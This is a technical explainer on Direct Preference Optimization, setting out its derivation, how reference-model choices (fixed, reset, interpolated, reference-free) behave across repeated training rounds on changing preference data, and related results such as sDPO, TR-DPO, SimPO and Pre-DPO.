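# Limits of Direct Preference Optimization on sequential and changing preference data

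## What DPO optimizes, and what a stream of preferences changes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had been using to steer language models towards responses that people like. DPO reduces that procedure to a single loss function, and the reduction works because several things stay fixed while the model trains. They rarely stay fixed for a deployed model, because new comparisons arrive in batches, people change their minds, and the model writes differently after each update.

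### Learning from comparisons

DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. For example, the prompt might be a long forum post to summarize, and the labeller picks the summary that keeps the main points. That summary is the chosen response and the other is the rejected one. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$.

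A comparison yields only an order, so something has to connect orders to numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

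The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for the first response gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount of reward to every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and DPO depends on this.

Before DPO, developers used the pairs in two stages. They fitted a separate neural network, the reward model, so that its scores made the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Then they trained the policy by reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second stage pursues this objective:

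$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained to maximize reward alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

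All this is laborious because it means training several language models and generating text throughout. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF, many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of the procedure when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and most openly available "aligned" models had only had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). DPO let these groups skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop.

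### The derivation

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Take one prompt $x$. With the KL divergence written out, the quantity to maximize is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

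The denominator is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes a proper probability distribution out of them, and the expression becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, on which $\pi$ has no influence. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimal policy is the distribution itself:

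$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the optimal policy favors responses with higher rewards. Suppose the reference model writes only two responses to a prompt, equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy then writes the better one 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 55% with $\beta = 5$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

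The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy is thus optimal for some reward, called its implicit reward. Anyone with access to the probabilities of the policy and the reference model can calculate this reward up to a constant for each prompt. "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to some policy's implicit reward. The two differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, so they predict the same preferences.

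When we substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which subtracts one reward from the other, the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. The logistic function then contains only the margin, which is $\beta$ times the change, relative to the reference model, in the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

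$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the gap under the policy, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model.

The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded choices, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights:

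$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss takes four lines of code.

### What a training step does

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way:

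$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ weights each pair. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher, and 0.05 at a margin of 3. The leading $\beta$ scales the whole step. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate into poor text when they left out $\sigma(-m_\theta)$.

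The margin measures change from the reference model, so a positive margin does not imply that the policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 10 below that for the rejected one, and training narrows the gap to 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5, but the policy is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected response. The loss also does not fix the absolute probabilities. Lambert points out that the chosen response can become less likely during training as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

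Even so, DPO did well in its first tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Lambert lists several models from 2025 whose developers still used DPO or a closely related method, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, though he thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

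### What DPO holds fixed

The DPO loss is averaged over one dataset. In the original method, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model, and people label them before training starts. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) attribute this practice to the cost and delay of gathering human feedback.

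The reference model also stays fixed. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that only one term in the objective depends on the policy being trained, and that the derivation treats both the reward and the reference model as given. Because the preference pairs and the reference model don't change, a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory roughly in half.

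The reward $r(x,y)$ does not depend on the date, the labeller or the purpose of the comparison, so DPO assumes that all the pairs come from one reward function. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, observe that under this assumption a real change in preferences looks like label noise. Suppose 900 labels for one prompt favour response A over response B, and 100 later labels favour B. On their own, these labels give the lowest loss when $\sigma(m_\theta)$ equals the observed share, 0.9, which is a margin of about 2.2 in favour of A. That margin is right if the 100 later labels were mistakes and wrong if they record what people want now, but the loss is the same in both cases.

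### Four kinds of change

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes traditional alignment as a single pass over a static set of preferences. New regulations, shifting cultural norms and newly discovered failures all make that single pass inadequate, and rerunning the whole pipeline for each one is impractical. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers also need to add objectives without starting over, because they gather data for different objectives under different protocols.

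The natural response is to run another round of DPO on each new batch, starting from the model that the previous round produced. The loss in the second round is averaged over only the second batch, so the first batch affects that round only through the starting weights and, if the developer also makes the latest model the new reference, through the reference model. How much damage this does depends on what changed between the batches.

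Sometimes only the subject of the preference pairs changes. For example, a company might train a cooking assistant on pairs about recipes and a year later collect pairs about wine. People still want clear and correct answers, and the old labels remain true. The new pairs affect DPO's assumption of a fixed dataset, but one reward function could still fit both batches. Pooled training (a single DPO run on all batches together, with equal weight) would be a reasonable way to look for it. If the company instead trains on the batches in sequence, the loss in the wine round doesn't constrain answers about recipes, which can shift because both subjects share the same model weights.

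A new batch of preferences can also introduce a new objective. Suppose the first batch of labellers for a homework helper judged which answer explained more, and the second judged which was more suitable for a child. The earlier judgements are still correct, but the labels now express two reward functions, and the loss can fit only one. How well a single reward function can fit both sets of labels depends on the objectives. Bhandari and colleagues chose test settings that cover a range. Instruction following and honesty reward largely overlapping behaviour, while verbosity and coherence can interfere, since added detail may make an answer's organization less clear.

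Real data often change in subject and objective at once. HH-RLHF, a widely used dialogue dataset, has one subset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Bhandari and colleagues found that the two share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no pairs with flipped labels. If a model becomes less helpful after training on the harmless subset, flipped labels can hardly be the cause.

However, preferences do reverse. Readers who enjoyed a chatbot's emoji and exclamation marks one year may find them tiresome the next, and labellers will then reject the style they used to choose. Son and colleagues list new information, a different mix of people answering the questions, social influence and cultural trends as causes. A reversal breaks the assumption of a single reward function, because no function of prompt and response can rank A above B and also B above A. Son and colleagues therefore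 make the reward depend on time and give older pairs less weight.

Preference data can also become less useful even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose each stored pair for a customer-service assistant compares two rambling, three-paragraph answers, but after a few updates the assistant replies in two sentences. The labels are still correct for the responses they compare, but they give little help in telling a good short reply from a bad one. These pairs are off-policy, meaning that an older or different model wrote the responses, whereas on-policy data come from the current version of the model being trained.

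This mismatch affects both the fixed dataset and the reference model, because in the original recipe the reference model writes the responses that people compare. It arises even in a first round. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations written by a language model they could not identify, so they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference to bring the reference closer to the data. Liquid AI, which used a length-normalized relative of DPO for its LFM2 models, instead brought the data closer to the model. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling five responses from the company's own fine-tuned model for each of about a million conversations, and favouring those over the ready-made responses in a tie. Such measures help at the start of a round, but repeated rounds keep moving the policy away from whichever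 model wrote the stored pairs. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO as limited to behaviour that the initial model and the preference data cover well.

### Forgetting, backward transfer and replay

Continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with tasks arriving in sequence, supplies the vocabulary for what happens next. Forgetting is a fall in performance on an earlier objective after training on a later one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined a measure that covers both losses and gains, backward transfer. After each of $T$ tasks, test the model on all of them, and let $R_{i,j}$ be its accuracy on task $j$ once it has finished training on task $i$. Then

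$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big)$$

Backward transfer is the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks, from right after it learned each one to the end of training. If a model trained in three rounds scores 80% on the first task and 75% on the second right after learning them, and 70% and 77% at the end, the changes are −10 and +2 points, and backward transfer is −4 points. A negative value means forgetting, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Because backward transfer is an average, gains on some tasks can hide a serious loss on another.

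Replay means storing some pairs from earlier batches and mixing them into later training. Chen and colleagues write the loss as the loss on the current batch plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the stored examples, where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old tasks get.

Terms such as "forgetting" and "backward transfer" were developed for tasks whose old answers stay correct. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments on handwritten digits, the correct label for an image of a seven is still "seven" after the model learns later tasks. They recognized that the same input might need different outputs in different tasks, and their learner receives a task label with each example. DPO pairs have no such label. So when people have reversed a preference, a model that adapts correctly will score worse on the old test pairs, and this drop will count as forgetting when measured by backward transfer. Replaying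 the old pairs will pull the model back towards answers that people no longer want.

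## The reference model when DPO is repeated

Before a second round of DPO, a developer has to choose the reference model against which the new margins will measure change. The developer can use the original model in every round (a fixed reference) or switch each time to the model that the previous round produced (a reset reference). Bhandari and colleagues reset the reference in their experiments to match practical pipelines in which each new stage starts from the previously aligned model.

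*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that the reference model enters the DPO loss only as a constant offset for each pair, the term $g_{\text{ref}}$ in the margin. The choice of reference model sets these offsets, which determine whether the earlier batches still count in a later round.

### The target after several rounds

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $r_t$ the reward function that fits the labels in batch $t$. The formula for the optimal policy applies to each round separately. With a reset reference, round 1 ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}$ (proportional because the probabilities for each prompt still have to add up to one). Round 2 uses that policy as its reference and multiplies it by another exponential:

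$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{\,r_2/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{\,(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

After $T$ rounds the result is

$$\pi_T \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)$$

Every past reward stays in the sum at full weight. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses one step of this recursion to define the best policy for each new task.

With a fixed reference, the last round multiplies $\pi_0$ by the newest reward alone:

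$$\pi_T \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{\,r_T/\beta}$$

The optimum in round $T$ does not depend on the earlier rewards. The model starts the round with its weights from round $T-1$, but these affect only the path to the optimum, so they have no effect on the final model if training reaches that optimum.

Training on pooled data brings $\sigma(m_\theta)$ to the overall share of labels that favor an answer, so it averages the preferences. Resetting the reference model adds up the rewards instead.

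### Four batches of labels

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the original model writes equally often, and let $\beta = 1$. In each of the first three batches, labellers prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1 for A. In the fourth batch, they prefer A 27% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of −1.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. Under a reset reference, each round adds its reward lead to the log-odds. They go from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, then back to 2. The logistic function converts these numbers into probabilities.

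| Round | Labellers preferring A | Policy writes A: reset reference | Policy writes A: fixed reference | Policy writes A: pooled training so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 88% | 27% | 62% |

The best column depends on why the fourth batch differs. If people have changed their minds, the fixed reference gives the right figure, 27%. If the fourth batch came from an unusual group of labellers, the pooled figure of 62% is a better estimate of what people in general want. The reset reference gives A 95% after three rounds, although no batch contained a majority that large.

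A smaller $\beta$ makes the differences much larger. With $\beta = 0.1$, each round shifts the log-odds by 10 instead of 1. After the fourth round, the policy with a reset reference would write B about twice in a billion answers, and the policy with a fixed reference would write A about once in 22,000.

These figures hold only if each round reaches its optimum. Real runs usually stop much earlier, often after a single pass over the data. The batches must also contain enough comparisons of A with B to measure the shares. Labels on these two answers do not determine the probability of a third.

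If the policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt, a round of DPO would change only the entries for prompts in that batch, whichever reference the developer used, because the loss contains no term for other prompts. A round on pairs about wine, for example, would leave every entry about recipes unchanged. Even with a fixed reference, training would discard old preferences only for prompts that appear in the new batch.

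### Consequences of adding rewards

If several batches express the same preference, resetting the reference between them has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026), which studies rewards that a program can check, shows that $K$ exact rounds on one reward $r$ end at a policy proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{Kr/\beta}$. A single round with $\beta/K$ would end at the same policy. As $K/\beta$ grows, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, so it keeps rising until the policy writes only equally good answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the same kind of update and finds that it ends at the original policy restricted to its best responses.

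A $\beta$ chosen to keep the policy close to the original model therefore becomes less effective as rounds accumulate. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ can move the policy as far as one round at $\beta = 0.05$.

Labelling errors can add up in the same way. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds with a reset reference on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. After each round, the current model wrote new responses and a reward model ranked them. They then swapped the labels on a set fraction of the pairs. GPT-4.1-nano compared the resulting answers with those of the model before DPO, and the percentages below show how often it chose the newer ones.

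| Labels swapped | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The derivation explains the top and bottom rows. With clean labels, each round adds reward in the right direction. With 70% of the labels swapped, most labels favor the worse response, and each round makes the model worse. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information, and the win rate hardly changes.

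The rows for 10% and 30% are harder to explain, since most labels are still correct there and the sum should keep improving the model. The test set has only 1,000 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the drop from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance. However, on prompts from a different dataset, the win rate at 10% noise fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is too large a drop to be chance. Fu and Xue blame over-optimization, where training continues past the point at which a better score on the training objective produces better answers.

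A reversal has to undo the accumulated sum before it shows in the policy's behaviour, so the longer people have held a preference, the longer the model takes to follow when they drop it. In the four-batch example, the policy needs four reversed batches to get from 95% down to 27%, with log-odds of 2, 1, 0 and −1 after each one. If thirty batches had favoured A, it would need thirty-one. With a fixed reference, the policy needs one round in either case.

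However, adding rewards suits a developer who wants to introduce a new objective. Resetting the reference would train the homework helper on the sum of its two rewards, one for fuller explanations and one for suitability for children. With a fixed reference, the new objective would replace the old one on any prompt in the second batch.

So ideal DPO with a reset reference does not cause forgetting. A later reward can outweigh an earlier one, but the earlier one stays in the sum and keeps its full effect on prompts where the later reward is the same for every response. When a real model gets worse at recipes after a round on wine, the cause must be something the derivation leaves out, such as the weights shared by the two subjects or the lack of recipe pairs in the wine batch.

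The sum also affects how researchers should measure progress. In round 4 of the example, the optimal margin is −1 relative to the reset reference but +2 relative to the original model. Bhandari and colleagues therefore reset the reference for training but use the original model as the reference in every evaluation, so that scores from different rounds can be compared.

### References between the original and the latest model

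A developer can also penalize distance from both models at once. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives such a rule for conversations with several turns. In simplified form, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1 as the weight on the latest policy, each round ends at

$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\,1-\rho}\; \pi_{t-1}^{\,\rho}\; e^{\,r_t/\beta}$$

and after $T$ rounds the policy is

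$$\pi_T \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho^{\,T-t}\, r_t\Big)$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the fixed reference and $\rho = 1$ the reset reference. For values in between, old preferences fade gradually because each reward loses a constant fraction of its weight per round. DPO can use this rule without changing its loss. The offset for each pair becomes $(1-\rho)$ times the original model's gap plus $\rho$ times the latest model's gap.

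The best-known experiments vary the reference in other ways, using data whose preferences do not change. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) divide the preference data into steps and reset the reference after each one. They argue that DPO pushes the policy's gap $g_\theta$ above the reference model's gap $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a reference that already favours the chosen responses sets a higher floor for $g_\theta$. In a preliminary test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three different references. Its average score on four standard benchmarks was 68.87 with its own starting point as reference, 67.86 with a much larger 70-billion-parameter model, and 70.13 with a small model that had already been through DPO.

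The main experiment trained SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,000 pairs from the OpenOrca dataset and then, with a reset reference, on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The average score on the same benchmarks reached 74.31, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on both datasets together and 69.51 before any preference training. Much of the gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the score was 72.45 instead of 67.90.

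But when Kim and colleagues divided the same data at random instead of by source, the average was 72.56, no better than ordinary DPO, so resetting the reference was not enough to produce the gain. They attribute the gain to the order of the datasets, since OpenOrca was easier for the starting model. They report no run with the order reversed, so the benefit could also come from keeping each source together.

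The derivation predicts the null result for the random split. If each prompt falls into only one step, its reward enters the sum once, just as in pooled training. Rewards can still accumulate if what the model learns in one step carries over to new prompts, and to some extent it did. Before training, the average gap on the UltraFeedback pairs was −38.6, so the model favoured the rejected responses. After the OpenOrca step it was −25.1, although the model had not yet trained on any UltraFeedback pairs. After the UltraFeedback step it was 84.35, which Kim and colleagues read as overfitting. They warn developers against borrowing a reference model that may have trained on the same pairs.

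*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during a single DPO run in one of two ways. The hard update replaces the reference with the current policy every $\tau$ training steps. The soft update moves the reference's weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's weights after every step. At $\alpha = 0.6$, if the policy stopped changing, the difference between their weights would shrink to about 1% of its size in five steps, so the reference stays close to the policy.

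TR-DPO updates the reference model during training to keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely. As a pair's margin grows, the factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ approaches zero and the loss surface flattens. The TR-DPO paper suggests that this may make such a decline hard to reverse. A new reference returns the margins to zero and restores the slope. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved some probability to responses that appeared in no pair, and both versions of TR-DPO reduced this.

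Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO on real dialogue and summarization data, using Pythia models of three sizes and both kinds of update. With GPT-4 as judge, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of the 12 comparisons. In summarization at 6.9 billion parameters, for example, TR-DPO won 49.4% of the time and lost 41.0% with the hard update, but won 40.0% and lost 47.8% with the soft update.

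The largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model judges answers to general instructions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, the win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. For Meta's instruction-tuned version, it rose from 40.3% with DPO to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from an earlier paper whose setup they had copied, so differences between the two groups' training runs may account for part of the gains.

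"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" also tests whether lowering $\beta$ works as well as updating the reference model. Pythia models were trained with several values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 rated their answers to 150 provocative prompts. Far from the original model, TR-DPO's answers scored higher than ordinary DPO's at the same KL divergence. If every run reached its optimum, repeated rounds on one reward would produce the same series of policies as single rounds with lower values of $\beta$, so answers at the same KL divergence should be equally good. Real runs don't reach their optimum, so TR-DPO's advantage must come from the path that training takes.

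To handle noisy labels, Fu and Xue build the reference after each round by averaging the parameters of the original model and all the policies so far, giving more weight to those that better fit the preference pairs. With 10% of labels swapped, the third-round win rate was 68.4%, compared with 59.7% for the plain reset reference and 63.7% for an equal average. The win rate also rose with clean labels, from 63.9% to 70.8%, so resistance to noise cannot fully explain the improvement. These results come from one small model and one automatic judge.

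Averaging model weights can give the oldest preferences the most influence, which is a drawback if people have since changed their minds. Suppose it works roughly like averaging log-probabilities and every model counts equally. The reference for round 4 would then carry half of the first round's reward, a third of the second's and a quarter of the third's.

Other recent proposals are more flexible about the choice of reference. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that improves itself over many phases and updates its reference cautiously between them, because its newer data would fit the original reference badly. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) builds on a loss that takes a weighted average of separate DPO terms, one for each of several references. Such a loss could include both the original and the latest model, but the developer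 would still have to decide how to weight them.

### Losses without a reference

Another answer is to drop the reference model altogether. The best-known loss of this kind is SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024. It uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward, divided by the length of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

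Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, and $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that SimPO's reward, unlike DPO's margin, ranks responses by the same per-token likelihood that governs what the model generates.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that, apart from the length correction and $\gamma$, SimPO amounts to DPO with a constant in place of the reference model. The target in the derivation then loses both the factor $\pi_0$ and the earlier rewards. Suppose A and B are single-token answers, $\gamma$ is zero and $\beta = 1$. After the fourth batch, SimPO's target for A is 27%, the same as with a fixed reference. But if the original model had written A 99% of the time, the target for A would be 97% with a fixed reference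 and still 27% with SimPO.

SimPO can therefore follow a reversal in one round, but preserving the rest of what the model has learned depends on stopping training before it reaches the target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible because of overfitting. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite Meng and colleagues for the finding that training without a reference is less robust and raises the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

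Pan and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO after tuning both, and then tried to combine the strengths of the two. They first train a model with either loss, then train the original model again with DPO on the same pairs, using the first result as the reference. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The "base" models had received only supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and the "instruct" models trained on pairs of their own responses.

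| Model | DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, reference from DPO | Pre-DPO, reference from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 10.5% | 13.1% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% | 39.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 24.8% | 34.7% | 27.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.6% |

SimPO did much better than DPO on the base models and slightly worse on the instruct models. Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO's length correction matters less for the instruct models because the responses in each of their training pairs were closer in length. Adding a reference model back to SimPO improved results in all four cases.

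It is not obvious from the target why a trained reference helps. For the Llama base model, the best $\beta$ was 0.005 for ordinary DPO and 0.05 for the second run of Pre-DPO. The rewards in the exponent add up to $r/0.005 + r/0.05$, or $220\,r$, compared with $200\,r$ for ordinary DPO. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.005 to about 0.0045 in ordinary DPO would have the same effect on the target, and a change that small is unlikely to raise the win rate from 10.5% to 12.5%.

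Pan and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from how pairs are weighted. Ordinary DPO starts with equal weights. With a trained reference, pairs on which the reference favours the chosen response by a large margin get more weight from the first step, and pairs that conflict with what it learned get less. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the Llama base model only to 11.0% and lowered the instruct model to 35.2%.

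The benefit was less reliable when the reference came from other data. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback at random into two halves and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each. On the first half, ordinary DPO reached 11.6%, compared with 13.9% using a reference trained on the same half and 12.9% using one trained on the other half. On the second half, ordinary DPO reached 13.9%, compared with 14.1% using a reference trained on the same half and 13.8% using one trained on the other. Both halves reflect the same preferences, so a reference from an earlier batch with different preferences would probably help even less.

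## Why fitted and replayed pairs keep being pushed

DPO would reach the optimal policies in the previous section if training ran to completion. Real runs take a limited number of steps. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ in the gradient sets how strongly each step pushes a pair's chosen and rejected responses apart. This factor shrinks as the policy fits the pair but never reaches zero, and resetting the reference model restores it to its starting value.

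### How the push fades

The third column of the table gives the change in the policy's gap $g_\theta$ that produces each margin when $\beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the training time for a single pair to reach that margin from zero. If the margin grows at a rate equal to the gradient weight, this time is $t = m + e^{m} - 1$, in arbitrary units.

| Margin | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Change in gap at $\beta = 0.1$ | Training time from margin 0 |
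|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | −40 | – |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 40 | 58 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 60 | 408 |

The margin never stops growing, but after a while it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time.

Researchers who want to adapt DPO to a stream of data disagree about what is wrong with this behaviour. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, argue that DPO "treats every sample with equal force", so that training keeps pushing pairs the model has already learned and overwrites older knowledge. The claim of equal force is not literally true, since the table shows that a pair at margin 4 gets about one twenty-eighth of the push of a pair at margin 0. But the push never reaches zero, so a weaker version of their concern holds. They address it by multiplying the loss by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows.

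Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, argue the opposite, that DPO's gradient eventually falls below any given threshold and leaves the model without the momentum to keep learning. They add a second, competing module to sustain the gradient. Their argument is consistent with the table while the model trains on pairs it has already fitted. But a new batch brings pairs with margins near zero, and pairs that contradict what the model has learned get the most weight. Qi and colleagues also take the DPO loss to lie between 0 and $\log 2$, which is true only for positive margins; at a margin of −4, the loss is about 4.

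Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the steps hardly change if the gradients of all pairs shrink tenfold together. In practice, a pair's influence therefore depends on its weight relative to the other pairs in training at the same time, and shrinking gradients do not by themselves stop learning.

### Labels that always agree

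When 90% of the labels on a pair favour one answer, the pushes from the majority and minority labels balance at a margin of 2.2. When every label favours the same answer, there is no opposing push, so a larger margin always gives a lower loss and no finite margin minimises it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the KL penalty does not prevent this. An infinite margin requires an infinite gap whether $\beta$ is 0.01 or 100, so the rejected response ends with a probability of zero in either case. Raising $\beta$ to keep the policy near the reference model changes how fast the policy moves away, but not where it ends up.

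Unanimous labels are common because many preference datasets contain only one label per pair. Several labels can also agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer answer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time, and DPO then treats a moderate preference as an absolute one.

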